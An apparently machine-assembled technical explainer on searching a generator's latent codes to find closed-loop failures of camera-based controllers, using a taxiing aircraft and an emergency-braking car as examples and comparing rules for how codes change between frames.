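# Search algorithms for finding closed-loop failures of camera-based controllers through a generator's latent codes

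## What does the search look for, and what does it vary?

A camera-based controller is a neural network that turns a camera image into a control action, such as a steering angle or a braking command. Self-driving cars and drones use these controllers. Engineers need to know when the controllers fail, but waiting for accidents on real roads is slow and dangerous, so they do much of the testing in simulation. A computer varies the conditions and looks for a combination that leads to an accident. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this task falsification, because a single accident refutes the claim that the system is safe.

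Many of the conditions that affect a camera-based controller are visual. The same spot on a runway can look different from one moment to the next, and some of these differences may mislead the controller's neural network. A generator, a second neural network that produces camera images, lets a computer vary how the scene looks by changing a few input numbers.

### The taxiing aircraft and its closed loop

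Researchers studying this problem often use the same small example, an aircraft that taxies along a runway by itself. Its code and data come from *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, a course project by Katz, Corso and Strong that its contributors developed further in 2021. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, and it rolls at a constant 5 m/s. A camera on the right wing takes a picture once a second, and software shrinks each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels.

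A small neural network then estimates two quantities from the picture. The crosstrack position $p$ is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, positive on one side (say the right) and negative on the other. The heading error $\theta$ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway. Together $p$ and $\theta$ make up the state of the system. A steering rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle,

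$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where the hats mark estimates as opposed to true values. The aircraft holds this angle for one second. By then it is somewhere else, so the next picture is different too. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop: each action changes the state, and the state shapes the next image. The aircraft has left the runway when $|p|$ exceeds 10 m.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists the heading error in radians, but the data files of Katz and colleagues record it in degrees, and the steering rule makes sense only in degrees. For an aircraft 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the rule gives a steering angle of −3.7, which is a gentle turn in degrees but more than half a circle in radians. A reimplementation should therefore use degrees in the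 steering rule and convert to radians only for the sine and the tangent in the equations of motion.

Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, give those equations in steps of 0.05 s:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.05\,v\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.05\,\frac{v}{L}\tan\phi,$$

with speed $v$ = 5 m/s and a distance $L$ = 5 m between the front and back wheels. Since $v/L$ is 1 per second, a small steering angle of, say, 3 degrees turns the aircraft by about 3 degrees in one second.

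These formulas show why an error on one image need not cause a failure. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and one bad picture leads the network to estimate that the aircraft is 5 m to the right. The rule steers 3.7 degrees to the left for a second. By then the aircraft points 3.7 degrees to the left but has moved only 0.15 m off the centreline. If the network's estimates from the following pictures are correct, the rule starts to steer back at once. The deviation peaks at about 0.57 m, four seconds after the bad picture, and then shrinks.

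Repeated errors do more harm. If every picture makes the aircraft appear 5 m further right than it is, the aircraft settles 5 m left of the centreline, where the estimate is zero. This is badly off course but still on the runway. To push the aircraft over the edge, the errors must be larger than that for many frames or come in an order that the steering rule handles poorly.

An earlier experiment on the same taxiing task supports this. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, disturbed the pixels of X-Plane's images directly. For each frame, a tool for analysing neural networks computed the disturbance that changed the rudder command the most without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.02 on every frame, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the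 centreline. A limit of 0.027 also produced no failure. At 0.028, the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps of disturbance. Across all the settings where their tree search found a failure, it needed 11 to 46 steps.

A closed-loop failure depends on a whole sequence of images. A network can therefore be sensitive to small changes in single images and still steer safely, and a certificate that covers one image at a time doesn't establish that the network steers safely. To find closed-loop failures, a search has to vary the whole sequence.

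### Generators, latent codes and the prior

Simulating the closed loop requires an image for each state. A flight simulator can supply one, but nobody can write a formula for the set of images a camera might produce at a given position and heading. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a network to generate the images in place of the camera.

The images come from a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, in which one produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. As both improve, the artificial images become hard to tell from real ones. In the conditional version, the image-producing network also receives the state, so it learns to produce an image that fits a given position and heading. Only this network, the generator, matters after training. It is written $G(s, z)$ and maps a state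 $s$ and a short vector $z$ to an image.

The vector $z$ is the latent code, which is needed because the state does not completely determine the picture. For instance, the painted dashes of a runway's centreline appear in different places depending on how far along the runway the aircraft has rolled, and neither $p$ nor $\theta$ contains that distance. Changing the code while holding the state fixed produces a different possible picture for the same state. The taxiing generator's code has two latent variables, and the studies that use it let both range from −0.8 to 0.8.

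The variation a latent code can express depends on what varied in the training images. For the taxiing generator, Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images at random places on a clean 200-metre stretch of runway and labelled them with crosstrack position, heading error and distance along the runway. The generator receives the first two labels, so distance is the main thing left for the code to represent. This covers one known weakness, since Julian and colleagues found that their disturbances drove the aircraft off the taxiway only when it crossed the centreline in the gap between two dashes. But a search through this generator cannot find failures caused by features missing from that clean stretch, such as a puddle or an intersecting runway.

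During training, the codes are drawn from a fixed probability distribution called the prior, usually a uniform distribution over a box or a standard Gaussian. A search can use the prior in two ways. The prior shows which range of codes the generator was trained on, and far outside that range the generator has not been trained to produce realistic images. It also gives a rough measure of how ordinary a code is, so a search can prefer ordinary-looking failures to strange ones. Corso and colleagues describe a simple way to add this preference: subtract a term proportional to the disturbance's probability from the quantity being minimised. The user chooses the term's weight. A code that is rare under the prior corresponds to a rare scene only to the extent that the generator has learned how often different scenes occur.

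The numbers in a GAN's code have no direct physical meaning, as Akinwande and colleagues point out, so a range such as −0.8 to 0.8 does not translate into a range of weather or lighting. If a search finds that the code (0.31, −0.77) makes a controller fail, someone still has to look at the images and work out what is in them. For a driving scene, the same researchers trained a generator whose single latent variable is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The code for a failure then gives the sun's altitude, which explains the failure at least in part, but the designer has to decide in advance which physical quantities may vary.

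### The search problem

With these parts in place, one step of the closed loop is

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi(G(s_t, z_t))\big).$$

At each step, the generator $G$ turns the current state $s_t$ and the code $z_t$ into an image, the controller $\pi$ turns the image into an action, and the dynamics $f$ turn the current state and the action into the next state. In the taxiing example, one step lasts a second, so $f$ applies twenty of the 0.05-second updates above, all with the same steering angle. Repeating the step from an initial state $s_0$ to the end of a chosen time horizon gives a rollout, and the codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ at its successive frames form the code sequence. Together, $s_0$ and the code sequence determine the whole rollout, because nothing else in the loop is random.

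The search varies exactly these two things. It looks for the initial state and the code sequence that minimise a failure score $J$, the smallest safety margin that the vehicle reaches during the rollout:

$$\min_{s_0,\ z_0,\dots,z_T} J(s_0, z_0, \dots, z_T), \qquad J = \min_t\,(10 - |p_t|) \ \text{ for the taxiing aircraft.}$$

A score of zero or less means failure. Some methods maximise a reward instead, which is the same search with the sign turned round.

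Katz and colleagues built the generator for verification rather than search. Connecting it to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, the two latent variables and the two components of the state, instead of 128 pixels. For a network that small, existing tools can bound the steering angle over a whole region of inputs, and these bounds can be used to prove that no code in the box leads to an accident. The same arrangement can also be used to search for failures, and Akinwande and colleagues run such a search through a generator before they attempt a proof. A proof covers every code sequence at once but takes a great deal of computation for larger networks. A search tries one sequence at a time and works with networks of almost any size, but finding no failures does not prove that none exist.

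### Why codes and not pixels

A search could change the pixels directly, without a generator, as Julian and colleagues did. One reason to search the latent codes instead is that they contain far fewer numbers. A 16-second rollout of the taxiing aircraft has 16 frames, which together have 32 code values and 2,048 pixels, even though the images are far smaller than those of any real camera.

Random sampling does badly in a space that large. When Julian and colleagues replaced their analysis tool with 5,000 random pixel disturbances per frame and kept the most damaging one, the aircraft never went more than 5 m off the centreline, although the analysis tool had found failures at the same disturbance limit of 0.035. They avoided the problem by having the tool calculate the pixel changes, so the search chose only the strength and direction of the disturbance. This works for a network of 32 neurons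 but gets harder with networks of realistic size.

The other reason is that a failure caused by slightly altered pixels may not matter in practice. The altered image may correspond to no scene that a camera could record, so an engineer may reasonably question why the failure is worth worrying about. A generator has learned to produce images like those in its training data, so a failing code at least produces an image that resembles a runway.

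Generators differ a good deal in how closely their images resemble the simulator's. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator frames, using a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The small taxiing generator scored 0.85. A greyscale GAN for a driving scene scored 0.45, because it got the average brightness about right but lost the structure of the scene. A failure found through the driving GAN shows only that the controller fails when paired with that generator, so it needs confirming with images from the original simulator or a real camera before anyone attributes it to the car. A generator can also hide failures by leaving out the confusing details that would cause them.

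How the latent codes should change from frame to frame is a separate problem. Each generated image may look fine on its own, but in a sequence the centreline dashes may jump to a new place every second, which a camera on an aircraft rolling along the ground could never record.

### A score that a search can follow

Two invented rollouts of the taxiing aircraft, both starting 2 m left of the centreline, illustrate the failure score.

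| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A: position $p$ (m) | −2.0 | −2.6 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −1.5 | −0.7 | |
| Rollout A: margin $10 - \lvert p\rvert$ (m) | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Rollout B: position $p$ (m) | −2.0 | −3.1 | −5.0 | −7.1 | −8.7 | −9.1 | |
| Rollout B: margin $10 - \lvert p\rvert$ (m) | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

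Neither aircraft leaves the runway, so a yes/no score would be "no failure" for both and would give no reason to prefer the codes of rollout B to those of rollout A. The failure score is lower for B, where the aircraft came within 0.9 m of the edge, so B's codes are a better place to continue the search. If a small change to them lowers the score to 0.6, the change is worth keeping, and a few more such changes may bring the score below zero.

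With a yes/no score, a search can do little better than draw code sequences at random until one leads to a failure. If one sequence in ten thousand does, that takes ten thousand rollouts on average, and the rollouts before the first failure give no guidance on where to look next. Corso and colleagues likewise say that random search is inefficient or hopeless when failures are rare, and that a graded measure of safety can steer the search towards dangerous cases. Random search is enough when failures are common. On a braking benchmark, for example, Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failing trajectories by uniform sampling alone.

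A graded score can also mislead the search. In the experiment of Julian and colleagues, with pixel changes of up to 0.035, disturbances that always pushed the network's output in the same direction did not get the aircraft off the taxiway. The search found a failure only by first making the aircraft turn right and then swinging it sharply left over the edge. A method that judged each frame by how much closer it brought the aircraft to the left edge would have rejected the right turn. The failure score has local minima, points where every small change makes the score worse although a much better one exists elsewhere. The methods that search codes differ largely in how they escape these minima.

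Taking the minimum over time also has a drawback, because the score then depends only on the rollout's moment of closest approach. In rollout B, changing the codes does not affect the score if the position at second 5 stays the same and all other positions stay further from the edge than that.

### Failures that no image caused

Because the search may vary the initial state as well as the codes, it can find failures that have nothing to do with the camera. If the aircraft starts 9.9 m right of the centreline with its nose pointing 10 degrees further right, it drifts to about 10.3 m even if the network reads every picture perfectly, because the steering rule needs most of a second to bring the nose round. The search would correctly report a failure with a negative score, but the result would not show how well the network reads images. Testing that requires restricting the starting states to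 those from which correct readings keep the vehicle safe.

With this restriction, the taxiing system has very few failures to find. Cai and colleagues proved that from any start within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the aircraft ends up near the centreline, whatever codes between −0.8 and 0.8 the generator receives. Any failure in this version must therefore happen before the aircraft converges, most likely soon after a start close to the edge. The example is useful for explaining the search and checking that a program works, but it is a poor test of which method finds difficult failures unless someone changes the controller, widens the range of the codes or requires the aircraft to stay closer to the centreline.

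### A second system: emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a more demanding example in 2025, a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and has to brake in time. The state consists of the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. A neural network estimates the distance from a forward-facing image of 32 × 32 pixels, in greyscale or in colour. A second network combines this estimate with the true speed and chooses a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. The loop runs 20 times a second:

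$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.05\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u_t).$$

Akinwande and colleagues took the two constants, in m/s², from the released model. The constants printed in the 2025 paper, 0.0042 and 0.009, are about 600 times smaller and cannot be in m/s². At every step, the greyscale generator receives the distance and a newly drawn code of four latent variables, each between −0.01 and 0.01.

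Here the failure score is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the rollout. Because the car never reverses, this is the distance left when it stops, and a value of zero or less means a collision. The search problem differs from taxiing because a car that has braked too late cannot regain the lost distance and can only brake harder, whereas a taxiing aircraft that has drifted to one side can steer back.

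The search also has many more variables. An 11.9-second rollout has 238 frames, so its code sequence contains 952 numbers, compared with 32 for the taxiing aircraft. The same greyscale rollout would contain almost 244,000 pixel values.

Starting states need the same caution as before, because some make a collision unavoidable. Full braking gives 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. The benchmark covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and in a little under a third of that area the car will crash whatever the camera shows. Cai and colleagues divided the area into 10,000 cells, simulated each with the greyscale generator, and found collisions in 3,463. Most of those collisions were unavoidable. The cells where a better reading of the image would have prevented the crash form a thin band along the edge of the unavoidable region, so a search method that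 finds many failures on this benchmark may have found hardly any of the preventable ones.

### What the search needs from the simulation

Methods for searching codes place different requirements on the software that runs the rollouts, and these often determine which methods an engineer can use. Corso and colleagues classify systems as black, grey or white boxes by how much an analyst knows about their internals. A search calls for a slightly different distinction, based on which operations the method has to perform. A method may treat a system as a black box even when all of its parts are open to inspection.

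Black-box search needs the least information about the simulator. It submits an initial state and a complete code sequence, and receives a failure score. Bayesian optimisation, evolutionary search and CMA-ES (a method that learns which directions of change are promising) all work this way, so they can test a controller inside a simulator whose internal workings are undisclosed. However, they get no information about how the rollout led to its score. They also have to choose the codes for all frames together, and Corso and colleagues note that the space of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the rollout.

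Monte Carlo tree search builds the sequence frame by frame and needs to return to earlier frames to try alternatives. After seeing where one code at frame 8 leads, for example, it goes back to the state at frame 8 and tries another. Julian and colleagues built their search on a software interface with four functions: load a given state, advance by one step, check whether the run has ended, and check whether it has ended in failure. Loading a state is the hardest of these to provide. In the taxiing system a saved state is just two numbers, but in a full flight simulator it includes everything that affects what happens next, and the software may have no way to restore it. If the simulator behaves identically every time, the search can instead replay the codes from the start up to the frame it wants, though this takes more computing time.

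Gradient descent needs derivatives, which measure how much a small change in each number of the code sequence would raise or lower the failure score. With these derivatives, a single rollout shows which way to move every number at once, all 952 of them for the braking system. Computing the derivatives requires access to every step of the calculation from codes to score. The taxiing and braking systems meet this requirement because their equations of motion are short formulas and their generators and controllers are neural networks, for which standard software computes derivatives automatically. The requirement is not met if an external flight simulator replaces the generator or a supplier delivers the controller as a sealed program.

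Both example systems offer all three kinds of access. A researcher can run every method on the same controller and generator, with the same starting states and the same budget of rollouts or computing time. Any difference in the failures found then comes from the methods.

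## How should the latent code change from one frame to the next?

The search problem as stated lets every code in the sequence take any value in its range, so the painted dashes in the taxiing example can jump from one image to the next. If the code never changes, the dashes stay frozen in the image while the aircraft rolls forward. Neither sequence has temporal coherence, the property that successive images look like a continuous recording of one scene.

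A rule for the code sequence decides how much of this a search may do, and how many numbers it has to choose.

| Rule | Formula | Variables, taxiing (16 images) | Variables, braking (238 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code | $z_t = z$ | 2 | 4 |
| Independent codes | every $z_t$ free | 32 | 952 |
| Interpolation | $z_t$ lies between two anchor codes | 8 | 52 |
| Bounded change | $\lvert z_{t+1}-z_t\rvert \le \delta$ | 32 | 952 |
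| Autoregressive | $z_{t+1} = \rho z_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t$ | 32 | 952 |
| Scene and motion | $z_t = (c, m_t)$ | 17 | 478 |

The interpolation row assumes an anchor every five seconds for taxiing and every second for braking. The last row assumes that half of the latent variables stay fixed.

### One code or independent codes

Using a single code for the whole rollout suits conditions that hardly change during it, such as the weather or worn paint. It also makes the search very easy. With two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 289 points, so 289 rollouts cover the grid for a given starting state. The same grid for 32 independent variables has more than $10^{39}$ points. But a single code cannot represent anything that comes and goes, such as a shadow or a patch of glare.

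A search that chooses each frame's code independently includes every other rule as a special case, since it can choose the same code 16 times or codes that follow a smooth path. A proof that no independent sequence causes a failure therefore covers coherent sequences too. But a failure found with independent codes may depend on a jump between frames that cannot happen, so it doesn't prove that a coherent sequence can cause a failure.

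Julian and colleagues found the taxiing controller vulnerable at the gaps between the centreline dashes. On a real taxiway these gaps have fixed positions, and the aircraft passes one only now and then. A search that chooses each frame's latent code independently could show the controller a gap in every frame, which is a likely source of unrealistic failures.

In general, a quantity whose motion is known should be part of the state. For this generator, adding distance along the runway to the state would be better than any rule for the codes. The training images are already labeled with that distance, so a retrained generator could take it as a third input, and the simulation could add 5 m to it for each picture. The dashes would then move correctly, and the code would only have to represent whatever else varies.

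### Why the choice decides which failures exist

A small calculation shows how much the rule matters. Suppose that the code has only one effect, which is to add an error $b$ to the network's estimate of the crosstrack position. For small angles in degrees, the equations of motion become

$$p' = 5\cdot\tfrac{\pi}{180}\,\theta \approx 0.087\,\theta, \qquad \theta' = \phi = -0.74\,(p+b) - 0.44\,\theta.$$

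Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$p'' + 0.44\,p' + 0.065\,p = -0.065\,b.$$

If every picture makes the aircraft appear 5 m too far right, it is 4.8 m left of the centreline after 16 seconds.

If the error instead switches between +5 m and −5 m every second, each error accelerates the aircraft sideways at about 0.32 m/s², but the push reverses before the aircraft has gone far. The aircraft first strays about 0.3 m from the centreline, because no earlier push offsets the first one, and then settles into a swing of 4 cm to either side.

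Independent random errors fall between these cases. If each second brings a new error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the position has a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{0.065}{2\times 0.44}} \approx 0.27\,\sigma.$$

The equation treats steering as continuous, but the aircraft holds each steering angle for a second. Accounting for this changes the three results only slightly, to 4.9 m, 5 cm and 0.28σ.

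The loop is a low-pass filter, so it follows slow changes in its input and averages out fast ones. The averaging gets stronger as the frame rate rises. If the same loop received 20 images a second with independent errors, the spread would fall to about 0.06σ. Drawing independent codes at random is therefore a poor way to look for failures in a slow vehicle with a fast camera.

A search can avoid this cancellation by choosing the codes deliberately. It can choose the same harmful code at every frame, so independent codes can do at least as much damage as a single code. In this simplified loop they can do no more, because over 16 seconds an error at any frame pushes the final position in the same direction, so the worst sequence keeps the error at its limit. Independent codes cause additional failures only when the simplification does not hold, which commonly happens in two ways.

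The error depends on the state as well as the code. A picture that causes a 5 m error in the network's estimate on the centreline may cause only a 1 m error when the aircraft is 3 m to the left. A search that chooses each frame's code independently can switch to whichever code does the most harm at the new position.

The other is a loop that tends to oscillate, because errors timed to match its swing then build up. For a loop of this kind with damping ratio $\zeta$, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, the largest displacement that errors of at most $B$ can cause is

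$$B\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad r = e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}.$$

The taxiing loop has a damping ratio of 0.87, for which the formula gives 1.01 $B$, so timing the disturbances adds almost nothing. At a damping ratio of 0.3 it gives 2.2 $B$. The earlier taxiing experiment, which used a different steering rule, does show such a build-up. When Julian and colleagues let their tree search choose among six disturbances, it found a failure that no constant push could produce, in which the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

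### Interpolating between a few codes

Interpolation lets the scene change gradually while keeping the number of variables small. The search chooses anchor codes at, for example, 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and a formula fills in the codes between them. With $\tau$ running from 0 at anchor $a$ to 1 at anchor $b$, linear interpolation is

$$z(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,a + \tau\,b.$$

Linear interpolation between anchors causes problems under a Gaussian prior when the code has many latent variables. The norm of a code with $d$ latent variables (its distance from the origin) is nearly always close to $\sqrt d$. For $d = 512$ that is 22.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Two codes drawn independently are almost at right angles, so the point halfway between them has a norm of about 16. That is more than nine standard deviations below the usual value, so the generator was trained on practically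 no such codes. A rollout that uses linear interpolation passes through this region between every pair of anchors.

Spherical interpolation goes round instead of cutting across:

$$z(\tau) = \frac{\sin((1-\tau)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(\tau\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the anchors. At right angles the two weights become $\cos(\pi\tau/2)$ and $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$. Their squares add up to 1, so the norm stays near $\sqrt d$ all the way. If the anchors are nearly parallel, $\sin\Omega$ is close to zero and a program should switch to the linear formula, which gives almost the same result there.

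Linear interpolation is the right choice for the taxiing generator. The generator has only two latent variables, so the norm varies widely anyway, and the prior is uniform over a square. A straight line between two points in the square stays inside it, but an arc may not. For example, spherical interpolation halfway between (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.8) gives (0, 1.13), which is well outside the permitted range.

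The spacing of the anchors limits how fast the scene can change, so glare that lasts a fifth of a second cannot appear between anchors one second apart. In *StyleGAN-V*, Skorokhodov, Tulyakov and Elhoseiny (2021) found that linear interpolation between a video generator's motion codes made transitions unnaturally sharp when the anchors were close together and prevented fast movements such as blinking when they were far apart.

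### Limiting the change per frame

Another approach keeps a code for every frame but limits how much each latent variable can change between frames. With a limit of $\delta = 0.1$, each variable in a taxiing code can move by at most 1.5 over the 15 changes in a rollout, slightly less than the full width of its range. A search can choose the changes directly, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and clip any variable that would leave its range.

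A rule that excludes all large jumps between codes may still allow large jumps between images, because a generator can be much more sensitive in some parts of the code space than in others. A change of 0.1 might shift a painted dash by a few centimetres in one part and replace it with a gap in another.

Bounded changes also fit poorly with a Gaussian prior. If the search adds random steps to a code, the steps accumulate, and the code gradually drifts away from the values that the generator saw in training. The autoregressive rule corrects this by shrinking the old code slightly before adding something new:

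$$z_{t+1} = \rho\,z_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

If $z_t$ has variance 1, the first term has variance $\rho^2$ and the second has variance $1-\rho^2$, so $z_{t+1}$ also has variance 1. If the first code is drawn from the standard Gaussian prior, every later code therefore follows the same prior. The number $\rho$ sets how long a code persists. At $\rho = 0$ the codes are independent, at $\rho = 1$ the code never changes, and for values in between, codes $k$ frames apart have correlation $\rho^k$.

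The taxiing generator has a uniform prior, so it needs one extra step. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained it with latent variables between −1 and 1, then narrowed the range to ±0.8 because codes near the edge often produced faulty images. A program can run the autoregressive rule on Gaussian numbers $g_t$ and convert them with $z_t = 0.8\,(2\Phi(g_t) - 1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The resulting codes are uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8 at every frame and still change gradually.

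The effect of $\rho$ on the simplified taxiing loop is large. Suppose that the position error itself follows the autoregressive rule with a standard deviation of 5 m, an invented and rather bad value, and that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Including the one-second hold, the linearised loop gives these results after 16 seconds:

| Persistence $\rho$ | Standard deviation of position | Share of random rollouts more than 10 m off the centreline |
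|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.4 m | about 1 in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.3 m | about 1 in 55,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 m | about 1 in 74 |
| 1 (one code) | 4.9 m | about 1 in 25 |

The error on any single image has the same distribution in all four rows, so testing the network one image at a time would give the same result for each row. However, random rollouts almost never fail in the first row and fail quite often in the last.

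The effect of $\rho$ depends on the frame rate. At one image per second, $\rho = 0.9$ means the correlation takes about 9.5 seconds to fall to 37%. At 20 images per second, the same $\rho$ gives less than half a second, and keeping the 9.5-second decay requires $\rho \approx 0.995$.

A recorded run can be used to estimate $\rho$. For each frame, a program searches for the code whose generated image is closest to the recorded one, and the correlation between successive fitted codes gives the estimate. Katz and colleagues fitted codes to every training image in the same way to measure how well their generator covered the data. Their images came from randomly chosen positions, though, so estimating $\rho$ would require a new recording of an aircraft rolling along the runway.

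### Searching over the noise

Under the autoregressive rule the codes depend on each other, which is awkward for a search. If it changes $z_8$ and leaves the neighbouring codes alone, it creates two jumps. The simplest solution is to let the search choose the first code $z_0$ and the noise vectors $\varepsilon_0, \dots, \varepsilon_{T-1}$, and to calculate the other codes from them:

$$z_t = \rho^t z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \rho^{\,t-1-j}\,\varepsilon_j.$$

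A change to $\varepsilon_7$ now alters $z_8$ and, by shrinking amounts, all the codes after it, so the sequence stays smooth from there on. The search variables are independent again, as the prior density of the whole sequence shows:

$$\log p(z_0,\dots,z_T) = -\tfrac12\|z_0\|^2 - \tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\|z_{t+1}-\rho z_t\|^2}{1-\rho^2} + \text{const} = -\tfrac12\|z_0\|^2 - \tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\varepsilon_t\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

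The first form links each code to the one before it. In the second, each search variable has its own term, as it would if the codes were independent. A method designed for independent Gaussian variables can therefore run unchanged, and the sum of the squared search variables directly measures how unusual a sequence is.

The number of variables stays at 32. For any $\rho$ below 1, the noise can still be chosen to produce any code sequence, even one that flickers wildly, so the autoregressive rule by itself does not exclude any sequence. It does make flicker require unlikely noise. With $\rho = 0.9$, a latent variable that jumps from 1 to −1 in one frame needs $\varepsilon = -4.36$, which a standard Gaussian variable almost never reaches, whereas −1 is an ordinary value under independent codes. The rule therefore discourages flicker only if the search limits the size of the noise, for example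 to ±3, or adds a penalty on its sum of squares to the failure score.

### Separating the scene from its motion

In most scenes, some things stay the same and others change, which suggests splitting the code into two parts, $z_t = (c, m_t)$. The scene code $c$ stays fixed for the whole rollout, and the motion code $m_t$ changes from frame to frame.

*MoCoGAN* (Tulyakov, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a video generator with 50 latent variables for the content of a whole clip and 10 for the motion in each frame. A 16-frame clip thus has 210 code values, compared with 960 if all 60 variables changed every frame. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, turns independent Gaussian noise into a correlated sequence of motion codes. The autoregressive rule does the same with a fixed formula instead of a trained network. In both cases, the algorithm can search over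 the independent noise.

The split between scene and motion has to be trained. Tulyakov and colleagues trained the generator against two networks, one that scored single images and one that scored 16 consecutive frames. The second made the recurrent network learn realistic movement. An ordinary image generator such as the taxiing one never had this training, so fixing one of its two latent variables and varying the other would not separate the scene from its motion. *MotionVideoGAN* (2023) adds motion to an already trained image generator by training a recurrent network to move the generator's latent codes, again against a network that scores video.

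Skorokhodov and colleagues also keep a fixed content code but calculate the motion code as a continuous function of time. Random anchor vectors, usually 16 frames apart, set the strength, frequency and phase of a set of sine waves, and a correction makes neighbouring pieces join without a jump. On videos of faces, replacing these continuous codes with motion codes from a recurrent network raised an error score for 16-frame clips from 47 to between 132 and 180.

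To produce slower changes, *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) passes random noise through 128 low-pass filters of different lengths, the longest 20 times as long as the shortest. A search for driving failures could use the same idea to make clouds change over minutes and shadows over seconds.

These video generators cannot directly replace the taxiing generator, because they produce a clip from noise alone, so the clip does not depend on how the vehicle steers. Their way of organising the codes can still be used, but the generator must receive the vehicle's current state for each frame.

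### Correlated noise in video diffusion models

The best direct evidence for the autoregressive rule comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small corrections. The starting noise serves as the latent code. In *Preserve Your Own Correlation*, Ge, Nah and colleagues (2023) ran an image diffusion model backwards on real video frames to recover each frame's noise. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, was 0.206 between the noise for frames from the same video and 0.001 for frames from different videos. Drawing independent noise for each frame therefore doesn't reproduce the correlation in the noise recovered from real videos.

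They then trained video models with two kinds of correlated noise. Their "progressive noise" follows the autoregressive rule with $\rho = \alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ sets the amount of correlation. Their "mixed noise" adds a part shared by all frames to an individual part for each frame. In both, each frame's noise still has a standard Gaussian distribution, as *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) also points out.

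| Noise during training | Video error (FVD) | Image error (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 566.67 | 56.43 |
| Mixed | 337.40 | 31.57 |
| Progressive | 339.67 | 31.88 |

Lower is better in both columns. Progressive noise worked best at $\alpha = 2$, which corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.89$. Much stronger correlation made it hard to generate proper motion, and using identical noise for all frames froze the video.

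These numbers support correlated codes in general, but 0.89 comes from particular videos at a particular frame rate and may not suit a driving test. At its best setting, mixed noise changes far more from one frame to the next than progressive noise does (the change in each number has a variance of 1, against about 0.21), yet the videos are about equally good. The likely reason is that a video diffusion model processes all frames together and can smooth out differences. The near tie may not hold for the taxiing generator, which draws each picture separately, so any jump in its code goes straight into the image.

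Smooth noise does not guarantee smooth video, even in diffusion models. *How I Warped Your Noise* (2025) warns that the benefit depends on the training data and on how the model uses the noise, and that the noise has little effect on some models.

Another way to smooth ordinary video is to filter the frames after generating them. *ReImagine* (2026) adds a little noise to finished frames, then removes it while filtering out rapid changes over time. This doesn't work in a closed loop, because the filter needs later frames, which don't exist until the controller has acted on the current one. A search algorithm can filter the latent codes instead, since it can choose them all before the rollout starts.

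### One sun per rollout, or a new one at every frame

Akinwande and colleagues built a generator whose latent variable is the altitude of the sun. To train it, they recorded 240 drives at 20 frames a second and drew one altitude for each drive. In the verification, however, the altitude may take any value from 0 to 90 degrees independently at every step, so the sun may rise from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second and drop back in the next. The generator can produce these sequences because it generates each frame separately and learned nothing about the order of frames.

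Cai and colleagues also define the environment with a separate value at each step. This keeps a step-by-step proof manageable, because the next state depends only on the current state and a fresh code. If the code had to stay the same, the proof would have to track it as part of the state. For taxiing, that would increase the grid from $128^2$ cells (about 16,000) to $128^4$ (about 268 million) at the same resolution. They mention video generators such as MoCoGAN as an extension that will need more scalable methods.

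A safety proof that lets the latent code change freely between frames also covers the case where the code stays fixed. Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of 10,000 groups of starting states safe with this generator, so those results also hold for a sun that stays still. However, some states may be safe under any fixed sun but impossible to prove safe this way.

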